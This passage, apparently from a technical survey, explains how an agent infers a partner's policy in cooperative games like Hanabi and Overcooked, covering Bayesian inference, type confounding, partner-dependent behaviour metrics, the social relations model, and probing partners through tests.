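Calculating the ratio of 11 to 1 requires knowing which of the two situations the observer is in. They differ in whether the observer holds a useful card, and a Hanabi player cannot see its own hand. A spectator who saw both hands could do the calculation exactly, but the observer has to average over the hands it might be holding.

This can greatly weaken the evidence. If the observer thinks it has a 20% chance of holding a useful unhinted card on each turn, the probability of a hint under candidate 1 is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. Four hints in ten turns then favour candidate 1 by (0.34/0.55)⁴ × (0.66/0.45)⁶, which is only about 1.5 to 1. If the observer puts the chance at 50%, the probability of a hint is 0.55 under both candidates, and counting hints cannot distinguish them.

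This simple average leaves out some of the evidence. The observer also learns about its own hand from each hint and sees a card when playing or discarding it, so it could reassess the earlier turns on which it held that card.

The observer's inferences about its own hand and about the partner's policy also depend on each other. A turn without a hint suggests that the observer holds nothing useful if the partner follows candidate 1, but gives no information about the hand if the partner follows candidate 2. The observer therefore has to estimate the hand and the policy together. Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, do this with an extension of Gibbs sampling, a technique that estimates linked unknowns by drawing a random value for each in turn, given the latest values of the others.

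On each of their observer's turns, it uses its current guess about the partner's policy to draw a possible version of what the partner could see. It removes any candidate policy that would almost never have made the partner's last move. It then draws one of the remaining policies, favouring those that make the move probable given what the partner is assumed to have seen. Finally, it plays the response prepared for the policy it has drawn most often so far. Unlike an observer that maximises its expected score over the whole belief, it does not hedge between candidates.

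Zand and colleagues tested the method with seven Hanabi agents: four that follow hand-written rules and three trained by reinforcement learning. They assumed that the best partner for each policy is its own copy. In one experiment the observer's list contained the partner's policy, and in another it held only the other six. These are the average scores across the seven partners:

| Condition | Partner's policy on the list | Partner's policy not on the list |
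|---|---|---|
| No inference | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Inference, first game | 18.1 | 11.6 |
| Inference, after one earlier game | | 13.5 |
| Inference, after four earlier games | | 14.4 |
| Best single policy on the list | | 15.6 |

The scores without inference are about what an observer would get by picking a policy at random. Inference more than doubled the average score within a single game when the list contained the partner's policy. The inferred policy was usually correct.

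Recognising a partner helps only if the observer has a good response to it. HolmesBot, one of the rule-based agents, averaged 13.79 points with the observer when HolmesBot's policy was on the list and 13.31 when it was not, but the best of the other six policies averaged 17.49 with HolmesBot. A copy of HolmesBot may not be its best partner in this setting, or the observer may have been slow to recognise HolmesBot.

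### When the true policy is not on the list

When the partner's policy was not on the list, the average first-game score fell from 18.1 to 11.6. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because even the best remaining policy averaged only 15.6. The observer lost the other four points by choosing a worse policy or taking too long to find the best one. After four earlier games, it recovered most of those four points. In most games, the observer ended up with the policy that scored highest with its partner, so the most plausible wrong candidate was often also the most useful.

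Under a strict version of Bayes' rule, a candidate's probability drops to zero and can never recover once the partner makes a move that the candidate would never make. Consider a candidate that always makes a definite choice and again agrees with the partner in 62% of states. If agreement on each turn is independent, it has about a 9% chance of surviving five moves and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving a 24-move game. Strict elimination would discard it even though it might have led to a good response. The removal step used by Zand and colleagues carries a similar risk, and their algorithm doesn't specify what to do if no candidates remain.

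The usual fix is to assume that any candidate may occasionally make an unexpected move. Suppose the observer gives a candidate's intended move a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the alternatives. Canaan and colleagues counted 13 legal actions in an average state, so each of the 12 alternatives gets about 0.008. A move is then 108 times as likely under a candidate that predicts it as under one that doesn't. If one candidate correctly predicts 15 of the partner's 24 moves and another predicts 12, the observer will favour the first by 108³, or about 1.3 million, to 1.

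The observer would be almost certain of a policy that had failed to predict nine of the partner's moves in one game. It calculates each candidate's probability only relative to the other candidates, so the leading candidate can have a high probability and still be wrong. To test that candidate, the observer has to check how often its predictions match the partner's moves. If they fail much more often than the allowance for unexpected moves suggests, the observer has reason to fall back on a cautious response.

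The list can also lack a partner that adapts. In the earlier example, P cuts its hint rate for useful cards from 90% to 40% after its hints are ignored. A candidate with a fixed rate of 90% will predict P badly from then on. A candidate whose rule includes this reaction will predict P well, but the observer can recognise such a partner only if the list includes a policy like that. The Hanabi populations contain no such policies.

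Another approach is to make each candidate more flexible. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) estimates adjustable numbers within each candidate together with the candidates' relative probabilities. A single candidate could then represent every player whose hint rate depends only on whether its partner holds a useful card, and the observer would estimate the two rates during play. This covers partners with unusual rates, but not partners that base their hints on something else.

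An observer could also learn a partner's policy directly from examples. *Meta-Learning Action Conventions in Ad-Hoc Hanabi* (Sarmasi, 2021) predicts an unfamiliar agent's moves from ten of its games. The agent's partner in those games affects what can be learned from them. Ten self-play games of the timid player described earlier would not show what it does after receiving a hint, so a model could not learn that behaviour from them.

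### Grouping policies into types

The observer needs a response to each candidate, so a long list takes a lot of training. Many systems therefore group similar partners into types and train one response per type. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, show that this can produce a poor response even when the observer identifies the type correctly. The response that looks best for a type can even be the worst for every member of it.

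Their illustration is a pet boarding shop whose owner has two ways of looking after cats. The first pleased 600 of 1,000 customers and the second pleased 500 of 1,000, so she prefers the first. When she separates the kittens from the adult cats, the second turns out to be better for both. These invented figures for the two groups show how this can happen:

| Way of caring for cats | Kittens | Adult cats | All cats |
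|---|---|---|---|
| First | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Second | 160 of 200 (80%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The first way looks better only because the owner mostly used it on kittens, whose owners are easier to please. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Xing and colleagues call a similar problem in teamwork type confounding. It can arise because a learning agent adjusts its policy to the partners it meets, so the mix of partners affects both the agent's policy and the team's results. Collecting more games with the same uneven mix would not remove the confounding.

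The correction weights each partner's results by how common that partner is within the type, regardless of how often each policy met it. If half of all cats are kittens, the first way pleases 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% of customers, and the second pleases about 61%. Xing and colleagues built a training method, CTCAT, that reweights games to approximate this correction. They report that it was robust to type confounding in standard teamwork tasks and scenarios drawn from the real world.

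The response tables of Canaan and colleagues avoid the problem because every player in the population played the same number of games with each niche's elite. A system that trains its responses on clusters of partners is protected from it only if the designer controls which partners are used to train each response. Even with the right weights, a response chosen for the average member of a type may suit some members badly.

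### Learning the belief update

Calculating a belief by Bayes' rule requires a model that gives the probability of each move, and the calculation becomes slow when there are many possible policies and hidden states. Some researchers instead train a neural network to approximate it. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021) introduced MeLIBA, one of the methods that did not help in the small version of Hanabi mentioned earlier. MeLIBA learns how to update a belief while also learning a policy that acts on it. It represents the partner's lasting features separately from those that change during play. In the original experiments, it outperformed methods without this structure, but those experiments used hand-written partner policies. The designer still has to supply a range of training partners, which serves the same purpose as the list of candidates.

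*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) deals with an observer that cannot see its teammates' actions and has only a limited view of its surroundings. The observer has to work out which known team it has joined and which task the team is doing. A network takes the observer's own actions and observations and produces a probability for each combination of team and task. The observer then mixes the responses prepared for these combinations, weighted by their probabilities.

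Ribeiro and colleagues tested it in two grid games, one about gathering food and one about catching prey. Each team followed one of three strategies, such as heading for the nearest target and ignoring obstacles. The largest grids had 970,200 possible states, compared with fewer than 5,000 in earlier work that calculated the update from explicit tables. The researchers report that the observer identified known teams and tasks effectively and was able to help the teams. The study did not include unknown teams.

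The training data could bring observer interference back. Each team's games were recorded while the observer was learning its response to that team, so the observer's actions, which the network receives as input, differ from team to team. These actions cancel out in the exact calculation, but a network trained on these games can learn to treat them as evidence about the team.

For example, suppose the observer turns left 80% of the time in games with team A and 20% of the time in games with team B. The network could learn to treat a left turn as 4-to-1 evidence for team A, even though the observer itself chose the turn. During later play, an observer that thought team A was more likely would turn left more often, and each left turn would strengthen that belief.

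The results suggest that this did not seriously harm identification in the two grid games, where the observations may have been informative enough to outweigh it. A designer could remove the risk by having the observer use the same mixture of policies with every team when collecting training data.

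## Metrics that hold steadier across partners

A behaviour metric needs only a tally, whereas an observer that infers whole policies needs a list of candidates or a network trained on many partners. A metric that stayed roughly the same across partners would therefore be much easier to use. Canaan and colleagues had some reason to look for one, because their observer's average error was less than half as large for Communicativeness as for IPP.

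### What a metric has to do

A metric for use during play has to be observable, meaning that the observer can calculate it from what they see. It has to be steady, changing little from one partner to another. It also has to be useful for choosing a response, so players with similar scores on the metric should call for similar responses.

Improving a metric in one of these ways can make it worse in another. In the earlier example of partners that name rank or colour first, Risk Aversion was the steadier metric, but an observer cannot calculate it accurately during play. Its replacement, IPP, is observable but depends heavily on the partner's hints.

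IPP can also be a poor guide to the best response. Canaan and colleagues point out that a good player can have a low IPP if it follows a convention such as "a yellow hint means play your second card", because it plays cards that nobody has pointed at. A reckless player can have the same low IPP, but it needs a partner that gives it plenty of information, whereas the good player needs one that knows the convention.

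A metric can also be observable and steady but of little use. The timid player described earlier never hints until its partner has hinted, so its hint rate before the partner's first hint is zero with every partner. A player that never hints at all has the same rate. An observer should give the timid player a hint as soon as possible, because that unlocks its hints for the rest of the game, but an early hint unlocks nothing from the silent player. The metric is steady only because it leaves out how the player reacts to a hint, which the observer needs to know.

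### Using the same situations for every player

If a player's habits are fixed, a partner can change its weighted average only by changing d(s), the share of turns spent in each situation. One remedy is to give every player the same situations.

Canaan and colleagues did this to check whether their three searches had found the same players three times. Each player in the first population played ten games with a copy of itself, and the researchers saved all 149,611 game states. For each niche filled in all three runs, they presented these states to elites from different runs and counted how often a pair chose the same action. Pairs agreed 62% of the time on average, as mentioned earlier, while two players choosing at random among 13 legal actions would agree about 8% of the time. Players in the same niche were therefore far more alike than random players would be, but much of a player's behaviour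 still couldn't be predicted from its niche.

No partner takes part in this test, so a partner cannot affect the result, but the choice of states still can. These states all came from self-play within one population, so situations that arise only when a reckless player meets a constant hinter would be rare or missing. Two players could agree on most of the recorded states and behave quite differently in those situations.

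*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) makes a similar comparison within populations of eight agents in five Overcooked layouts. The researchers pool the agents' self-play games, replay them, and record how likely each agent is to choose each of six actions in every distinct state. They compare these probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when agents act identically and grows as their choices overlap less.

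This measure can distinguish players that have the same overall hint rate. In self-play, P, with its rates of 90% and 20%, hints as often as the player that hints on 55% of its turns whatever its partner holds. But the divergence between their hinting habits is about 0.12 bits when the partner holds a useful unhinted card and 0.10 bits otherwise.

The Overcooked study reports the divergence for each whole population and for its most similar pair, because a high overall figure could hide two nearly identical agents. The study's own population was about as diverse overall as one from Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains agents from different random starting points and keeps versions from several stages of training. In every layout, the most similar pair in the study's population differed slightly more than the most similar pair in the Fictitious Co-Play population.

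These comparisons require a copy of each policy. An observer playing with a stranger has only the turns that happen to arise, but it can sort them by situation, estimate the stranger's rate in each, and average those rates using fixed reference shares:

m_ref(P) = Σ r(s) × ĝ(s), summed over all situations s.

Here ĝ(s) is the observed rate in situation s, and r(s) is that situation's share of the reference mix. Demographers use the same calculation to compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

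Suppose P takes 100 turns with Q, its bolder partner. P hints on 18 of the 20 turns when Q holds a useful unhinted card and on 16 of the other 80, so its raw hint rate is 0.34. In self-play, the two situations occur equally often. Weighting them equally here gives a reweighted rate of 0.5 × 18/20 + 0.5 × 16/80 = 0.55, which matches P's self-play value.

The estimate becomes less reliable when an important situation is rare. If the turns are independent, the reweighted rate in this example has a standard error of about 0.04. It would be about 0.11 if Q held a useful unhinted card on only two of the 100 turns, because those two turns would still get half the weight.

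Reweighting fails when a situation never arises. If Q never held a useful unhinted card on P's turn, the observer would not know P's hint rate for such cards. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the reweighted rate could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60. More games with Q would not narrow this range. The observer could use other players' average rate instead, but it would then be guessing the habit it wanted to measure.

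In Hanabi, the observer also has trouble sorting turns by whether it holds a useful card, because it cannot see its own cards. It could wait until it plays or discards the card, or sort by something both players can see, such as whether the last move was a colour hint. But turns sorted into the same public category can involve very different situations with different partners.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) tests Hanabi agents trained by off-belief learning, which produces a ladder of policies. The first level learns to play as if all earlier moves had come from a random policy, and each later level learns to play as if they had come from the policy trained before it (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, 2023). The 2026 study measured how often agents' plays failed immediately after a partner's colour hint.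 In self-play, the failure rate was between 0.8% and 1.0% for agents at levels 2 to 5. With a level-1 partner giving the hint, it was 4.6% for the level-2 agent and 13.3% for the level-5 agent.

The public situation is the same in both cases, since the partner has just given a colour hint. But the study suggests that higher-level agents interpret such hints by a convention that a level-1 partner does not follow. Dividing the category further, for instance by whether the card was really playable, might make the metric steadier, but it would leave fewer turns in each category and more categories empty. A metric that removed the difference entirely would hide that the agent reads too much into an unfamiliar partner's colour hints, and that partner needs this information.

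### Using the same partners for every player

Another approach is to measure every player with the same panel of partners. Each player then has a row in a cross-play matrix, with one reading for each partner.

Psychologists use such tables to study how people treat one another. David Kenny and Lawrence La Voie developed the social relations model in the late 1970s and published an account of it in 1984. The model splits a reading into four parts:

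m(i with j) = grand mean + actor effect of i + partner effect of j + pair effect of i with j.

*The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) illustrates the model with the example of Alan smiling at Debby. Alan may smile a lot at everyone (an actor effect), people in general may smile a lot at Debby (a partner effect), or Alan may smile at Debby more than these two tendencies would predict (a pair effect).

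These invented hint rates show how the model applies to players of a game. Each row is a measured player, and each column is a partner.

| Measured player | With A | With B | With C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The grand mean is 0.43. An actor effect is a row's mean minus the grand mean, which gives +0.07 for A and −0.03 for both B and C. A partner effect is a column's mean minus the grand mean, which gives +0.03 for A, 0 for B and −0.03 for C. The pair effect is what remains in a cell after subtracting the grand mean and these two effects. For C playing with A, the pair effect is −0.13, since 0.43 − 0.03 + 0.03 − 0.13 = 0.30.

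B and C have the same average, but B hints most with A and least with C, while C does the reverse. Their self-play rates, on the table's diagonal, are 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C. B therefore hints more often than C when A is the partner, though someone judging by the self-play rates alone would expect the opposite.

Measured by sums of squares, actor effects account for 25% of the variation in the table, partner effects for 8% and pair effects for 67%. Even the best single number for each player would therefore miss most of the variation.

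A partner effect is fairly easy to correct. If an observer knows that the effect raises every player's hint rate by 0.03, it can subtract 0.03 from each reading. The average shortfall of 0.20 in the 2020 estimates of IPP was an error of this kind. Pair effects require a separate correction for each player, so the observer must identify the player before choosing a correction.

The observer can instead compare its reading with the column for its own policy. If it plays like A, a hint rate of 0.50 suggests B and a rate of 0.30 suggests C. If it plays like B, it will see 0.40 from both B and C and cannot tell them apart. This works only if the observer follows a policy on the panel. An observer that keeps changing its policy in response to the measured player has no column in the table.

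A panel of reference partners can be much smaller than the full population. Pairing all 311 players from one of the Hanabi searches with one another and with their own copies takes 48,516 pairings, while testing each with a panel of ten takes 3,110. Back and Kenny describe a similar way to reduce pairings, the block design, in which people interact only with members of another group, as in speed dating between men and women.

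### Estimating the effects

In human studies the diagonal is empty because people can't interact with copies of themselves. Software players can, and including those games affects the result. Without the diagonal, B's average in the example is 0.40 and C's is 0.35, so B now looks more talkative than C. The two averages cover different partners, but the standard correction for that leaves the order unchanged, with actor effects of +0.03 for B and −0.10 for C. Researchers who want to predict behaviour with strangers should therefore leave self-play out of the averages and report it separately.

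Testing players with only a few partners can also make their general habits seem more distinct than they are, because the pair effects that don't average out look like differences between actors. In *Mathematics of the SRM*, Kenny works through a table of six people's ratings of one another. The variance of the estimated actor effects is 1.77 with all six people, 1.89 when he analyses them in groups of five, and 2.11 in groups of four. His correction, which estimates the variance for an unlimited number of partners, gives 1.31 for all three group sizes.

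Chance can also look like a pair effect. Back and Kenny recommend observing each pair at least twice, because one observation is not enough to separate a lasting pair effect from random error. If a player hints on about 40% of its turns, a rate based on 100 independent turns has a standard error of about 0.05, almost as large as the pair effects of 0.07 in the example. With 2,400 turns, or about 100 games of Hanabi, the standard error falls to 0.01.

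*Peer Pressure* (2026) applies this kind of check to a table of success rates for programs that attack code and programs that defend it, with 120 attempts per cell. The variance of the pair effects was six times what random sampling would produce, so differences in general skill could not explain the whole table. Two rows cross when one program does better than the other against some opponents and worse against others. The study rejects counting these crossings as a shortcut, because noise alone made about 14 of the 15 pairs of rows cross.

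### How much the partner matters in practice

The size of the pair effects depends on which players are in the table. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) reports the average score for every pairing of seven rule-based players. Two of the seven scored almost nothing with anyone. In the same split of the other five players' scores, pair effects account for only about 2% of the variation, so a player's general ability predicts its score with any of the others quite well.

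The same study trained five agents by self-play using Rainbow DQN, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each possible action. These agents also did well with one another, averaging between 17.8 and 19.3 points in every pairing, but they scored very poorly with the rule-based players. A table containing both families would have large pair effects, even though scores within each family look steady.

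Nekoei and colleagues found a similar division among trained Hanabi agents. Agents trained by off-belief learning scored well with each other and badly with agents trained by ordinary self-play. A researcher who tested a metric within only one of these groups could easily conclude that the choice of partner hardly affects it.

Self-play can also understate how well a player does with other partners. When Canaan and colleagues trained Rainbow agents with rule-based partners, the agents reached reasonable scores with those partners but failed with their own copies. The agents see only the last action in the game's history, so they could not have done better with the rule-based partners by adapting to them during a game.

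A follow-up by Canaan and colleagues, *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, examined communication between the players as well as their scores. Most Rainbow agents learned to play well only with their training partners, but training with one rule-based player produced a much more general policy. A Rainbow agent's style therefore depends on the partners it trained with. This differs from partner dependence because the training partner changes the policy itself.

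In some tasks the partner seems to matter very little. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired five independently trained driving agents in every combination. The agents succeeded about as often, and drove about as realistically, with each other as with copies of themselves. Drivers may have fewer arbitrary conventions to settle than Hanabi players because roads and lanes already constrain how they move.

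These results concern outcomes, which may be more or less steady than habits. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) measures a habit directly by recording how much language models pay into a shared fund over ten rounds, when the group risks a loss if it pays too little. The models played beside partners who always paid 0, 2 or 4, at several levels of risk. For four of the models, the kind of partner explained most of the variation in their payments, and the level of risk explained almost none.

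The study compares these figures with those of a player that always makes the best response. That player's payments also change with its partners, but risk, alone or in combination with the partner, explains half the variation. The best response is therefore a better standard than perfect steadiness. The four models varied their payments with the partner, as a good player would, but did not adjust them to risk as it would.

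For a fifth model, Grok 4.20, most of the variation in payments came instead from its opening move. The opening payment is observable and cannot depend on the partner's play, because the model makes it before it can learn anything about its partner. It was also a good guide to Grok 4.20's total payments, but for the other four models it would have missed the main influence on their payments.

Measuring the partner's share requires the partners to vary. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), groups of simulated users comment on each other's posts. In groups of four language models, the choice of model explained a further 30.5% of the variation in comments per post, after allowing for each user's assigned persona and for differences between runs. Every one of these groups contained all four models, so this figure measures the effect of a user's own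 model, not the effect of its partners' models. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) avoids this problem by running a full round robin and using the social relations model to estimate separate effects for the model making a request, the model that holds what was requested, and the particular match.

Many published profiles still report only row averages. *PieArena* (2026) gives each language model a set of behaviour scores averaged over its negotiating partners, with confidence intervals. A narrow interval means the average is precise, but the model may still behave differently with different partners. B and C from the example would have identical profiles.

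### Describing players by the response they need

If a metric is meant for choosing a response, researchers can also sort players directly by the responses that suit them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this in *ZSC-Eval* to choose partners for testing cooperative agents. They train many candidate partners by rewarding them for different events, such as picking up a particular item, and then train an approximate best response to each. A simple way to choose a varied test set would be to count these events in each candidate's play and select candidates with different counts.

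Partners who behave differently can still call for the same response. Suppose one cook fetches onions from the left and another from the right, and neither delivers a dish. Their event counts differ, but the best response to both is to deliver dishes, so testing a player with both would measure the same skill twice. Wang and colleagues therefore count the events that occur when each partner's best response plays, and select the partners whose best responses differ most.

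The diversity of a set of partners is measured by the determinant of a table of similarities between event counts. For two sets of counts scaled to length 1, with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². It is 0.75 when c is 0.5 but only 0.19 when c is 0.9, so a near-duplicate adds little. Selecting partners by the best responses to them produced sets that called for more varied responses than selecting them by their own behaviour.

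Wang and colleagues also used rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, to compare their rankings of five training methods with rankings from games with people.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

These results are promising, but with only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The results also reflect the whole procedure, including how it generates candidates, so they do not show how much selection by best responses contributed. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether rankings from synthetic partners hold with people, and plans such a test with 100 participants.

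Sorting players by the best responses to them is useful by design, but an observer cannot tell which group a stranger belongs to during play, because it cannot train a best response to the stranger before the game. It needs some link between the stranger's behaviour and the stranger's group.

The system in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* provides such a link. Andrew Ni and his co-authors train pairs of cooks together, then swap partners between pairs. They calculate the similarity of two pairs by dividing the total score of the two mixed teams by that of the two original teams. If the original teams score 200 and 160 and the mixed teams score 150 and 120, the similarity is 270/360 = 0.75. A high value means that the partner trained for one cook also works well with the other, which is good evidence that the two cooks need similar responses.

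An algorithm called spectral clustering then groups the pairs so that most of the strong similarities fall within groups. In one kitchen layout, it divided ten pairs into three groups. The researchers trained one response for each group, along with networks that predict what a member of each group intends to do next, such as picking up an onion. During play, the observer compares these predictions with those of a network trained on all the groups, and follows the response for the closest group. The grouping depends on scores, but the observer identifies the group from behaviour, given what has happened so far in the game, so it never has to match an overall rate from self-play.

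This system equalled or outscored a single response trained for all partners in six of seven layouts with full visibility, and in all seven with limited visibility. Removing the grouping clearly lowered its score, but fixing the number of groups at anything from two to five made little difference. Average scores were also similar whether the networks' descriptions of intentions used 44, 11 or 6 categories, though finer descriptions scored slightly higher. When an observer has only a few responses to choose from, a fairly coarse description of its partner's behaviour may be enough.

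## Tests that change the partner they are meant to reveal

Canaan and colleagues also proposed that an observer try several strategies and compare its partner's responses. Choosing moves partly to learn how a partner responds is called probing. A well-chosen move can distinguish players that look the same in ordinary play, but it can also push the partner into a state it would otherwise never have reached. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) that running a test can destroy part of the evidence the tester is trying to collect.

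### Moore's four-state machine

A finite-state machine is always in one of a limited number of states. Its current state and the input it receives determine its next state. In Moore's machines, each state has an output, which is all the observer can see. The observer knows the machine's full table of transitions and outputs but not which state it started in. Moore's example has four states and accepts two inputs, 0 and 1.

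| Current state | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the output is 1, the machine is in state 4. If the output is 0, the machine could be in state 1, 2 or 3, and the observer has to try an input. Input 0 distinguishes state 1 from state 2, because the output changes to 1 if the machine was in state 1 and stays at 0 if it was in state 2. Input 1 distinguishes state 1 from state 3, and either input distinguishes state 2 from state 3. An observer that knows the machine started in one of two particular states can therefore find out which one.

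When all three states are possible, no single experiment is sure to identify the starting state. Input 0 takes both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and from then on the machine behaves identically whichever of them it started in. Input 1 takes both state 1 and state 2 to state 3. The observer has to begin with one of these inputs, so if the machine started in state 1, no later input can rule out the other state that led to the same place. Moore compared this result with the uncertainty principle in physics.

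The observer does learn which state the machine is in now. After input 0, an output of 1 means state 4 and an output of 0 means state 1. Moore proved that if every two of a machine's n states can be told apart, some experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs identifies the state the machine ends in. The observer can therefore still predict the machine from then on, but it may never be able to find out how the machine would have behaved without the test.

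An observer with two copies of the machine in the same starting state can identify that state by giving input 0 to one copy and input 1 to the other. The outputs are 1 and 0 if the copies started in state 1, 0 and 0 for state 2, and 1 and 1 for state 3. An observer with only one machine can't reliably return it to its starting state for a second test. Two more inputs of 0 would take it from state 4 to state 2 and then to state 1, but the observer doesn't know whether it started in state 1 or state 3.

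The same reasoning applies to partners in a game if each candidate policy is a finite-state machine. An observer can list the states of all the candidates in one table, and uncertainty about the partner's policy then becomes uncertainty about the starting state.

### Testing a partner that never forgives

Suppose an observer and a partner play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The observer values a point in the next round at 0.9 points now, so a payoff of x in every round is worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x.

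The partner is either an unconditional cooperator, which always cooperates, or a grim trigger player, which cooperates until the observer defects and then defects for ever. Both cooperate in every round of self-play and in every round with an observer that cooperates, so even a thousand such rounds would not change the observer's belief about which policy the partner follows. The observer has to defect to tell the two apart.

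| Observer's plan | With an unconditional cooperator | With a grim trigger player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for ever | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Defect from the start | 10 × 5 = 50 | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 |

If p is the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, defecting is worth 50p + 14(1 − p). This exceeds the 30 from cooperating when p is above 4/9. For any discount factor δ of at least 0.5, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ). The threshold is zero when δ is 0.5, so an observer that cares little about later rounds should always defect. It never rises above one half, because a patient observer also values the lasting gain from exploiting an unconditional cooperator.

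Waiting does not help, because cooperative rounds provide no evidence and so p stays the same. If the test is worth running, waiting only postpones the gain.

With p at 0.4, defecting is worth 28.4 points, so the observer should cooperate without learning the partner's policy, even though there is a 40% chance that it is giving up 20 points. If it could learn the policy beforehand, for instance from a record of the partner's game with someone who defected, it could expect 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 points. The information is worth 8 points to the observer, but only if someone else runs the test. Once the observer has defected, its best plan is to go on defecting with either kind of partner, so the result comes too late to affect its choice.

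The test also changes the behaviour metric. The grim trigger player's cooperation rate is 1 in self-play but 0 in the rounds after the observer defects. In a 100-round game, its overall rate would be 0.01 if the observer defected in round 1 and 0.51 if it first defected in round 51. The policy is the same in both games, so the rates differ only because the observer ran its test at different times.

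### Planning a test before running it

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch, computer scientists at the Technion in Israel, developed programs that explore how a rival behaves while playing against it. The agent they describe in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) learns a model of its rival and uses a strategy for exploration. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it did better than both agents that did not adapt and agents that used reinforcement learning, and exploration could improve its performance significantly.

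An agent that holds a single model of its rival will struggle to foresee the harm a test might do. After many rounds of mutual cooperation, the simplest machine that fits the record has one state and always cooperates. The best response to that machine is to defect. If the rival is a grim trigger player, the agent discovers its mistake only after its defection has permanently ended the rival's cooperation.

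The next version of the agent therefore kept several models. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, gave it a "mixed opponent model", a probability distribution over models of the opponent's strategy. The agent evaluates each action by its long-run contribution both to its expected payoff and to its knowledge of the opponent. For models that always make a definite choice, one standard way to write such a calculation is

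V(h) = max over a of Σ p(π | h) × [u(a, π(h)) + δ × V(h′)], summed over all models π.

V(h) is the value of history h, a is a move the agent could make, π(h) is the move that model π predicts, u is the agent's payoff for that round, and h′ is the history with both moves added. The agent considers how each model would respond, updates the models' probabilities based on that response, and repeats the calculation from the new history. A move that provokes a grim trigger player gets a low value because all the later payoffs under that model are 1 instead of 3. A move's value rises when what the agent learns from it leads to better choices later.

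Their 1999 article, *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems*, addresses this risk. An exploratory move can improve the agent's model but leave the agent in a much worse position. Comparing the outcomes that different models predict makes such moves easier to detect.

In the 1998 experiments, which also used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Carmel and Markovitch found that looking ahead in this way worked better than other methods of exploration. The two partners in the worked example suggest why. An observer that tests at random might have a 5% chance of defecting in each round. After its first defection it keeps defecting, which by then is the best choice with either partner.

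| Probability of an unconditional cooperator | Cooperate for ever | Defect from the start | Test at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 35.6 | 31.9 |

When the probability is 0.4, the random observer eventually runs a test it should have avoided. When the probability is 0.6, it delays a test it should have run immediately. An observer that looks ahead chooses the better plan in each row.

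The algorithm finds an almost optimal plan against the mixed model it is given, so the quality of the plan depends on which models the mixture contains. If the mixture contains no model that punishes a defection for long, the algorithm will treat defecting as nearly harmless. The agent would then learn about grim trigger players by defecting against one.

### A car that nudges other drivers

Testing may also change human partners. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated self-driving car that tests whether a nearby human driver is attentive or distracted. The car edges into the driver's lane, brakes in front of them, or inches forward at an intersection. An attentive driver is expected to react, for instance by slowing down, while a distracted driver may carry on. If the car kept out of the way, the two kinds of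 driver would behave much more alike.

The car holds a probability for each kind of driver and measures its uncertainty by the entropy H of this belief. With two possibilities, H is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The car plans a short sequence of movements to maximise the expected value of

H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × task reward.

The task reward covers ordinary aims such as avoiding collisions. The weight λ determines how much these aims count relative to information, and the researchers chose its value by experiment.

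To predict its later belief, the car needs a model of each kind of driver. Sadigh and colleagues first learned a general model from demonstrations in a driving simulator. In this model, the driver maximises a reward for things like making progress, staying in the lane and avoiding other vehicles. To represent a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding other vehicles. For each plan, the car calculates how each kind of driver would respond and how the car would then revise its belief. It averages the results, weighting each kind of driver by its current probability. The car plans again at every step.

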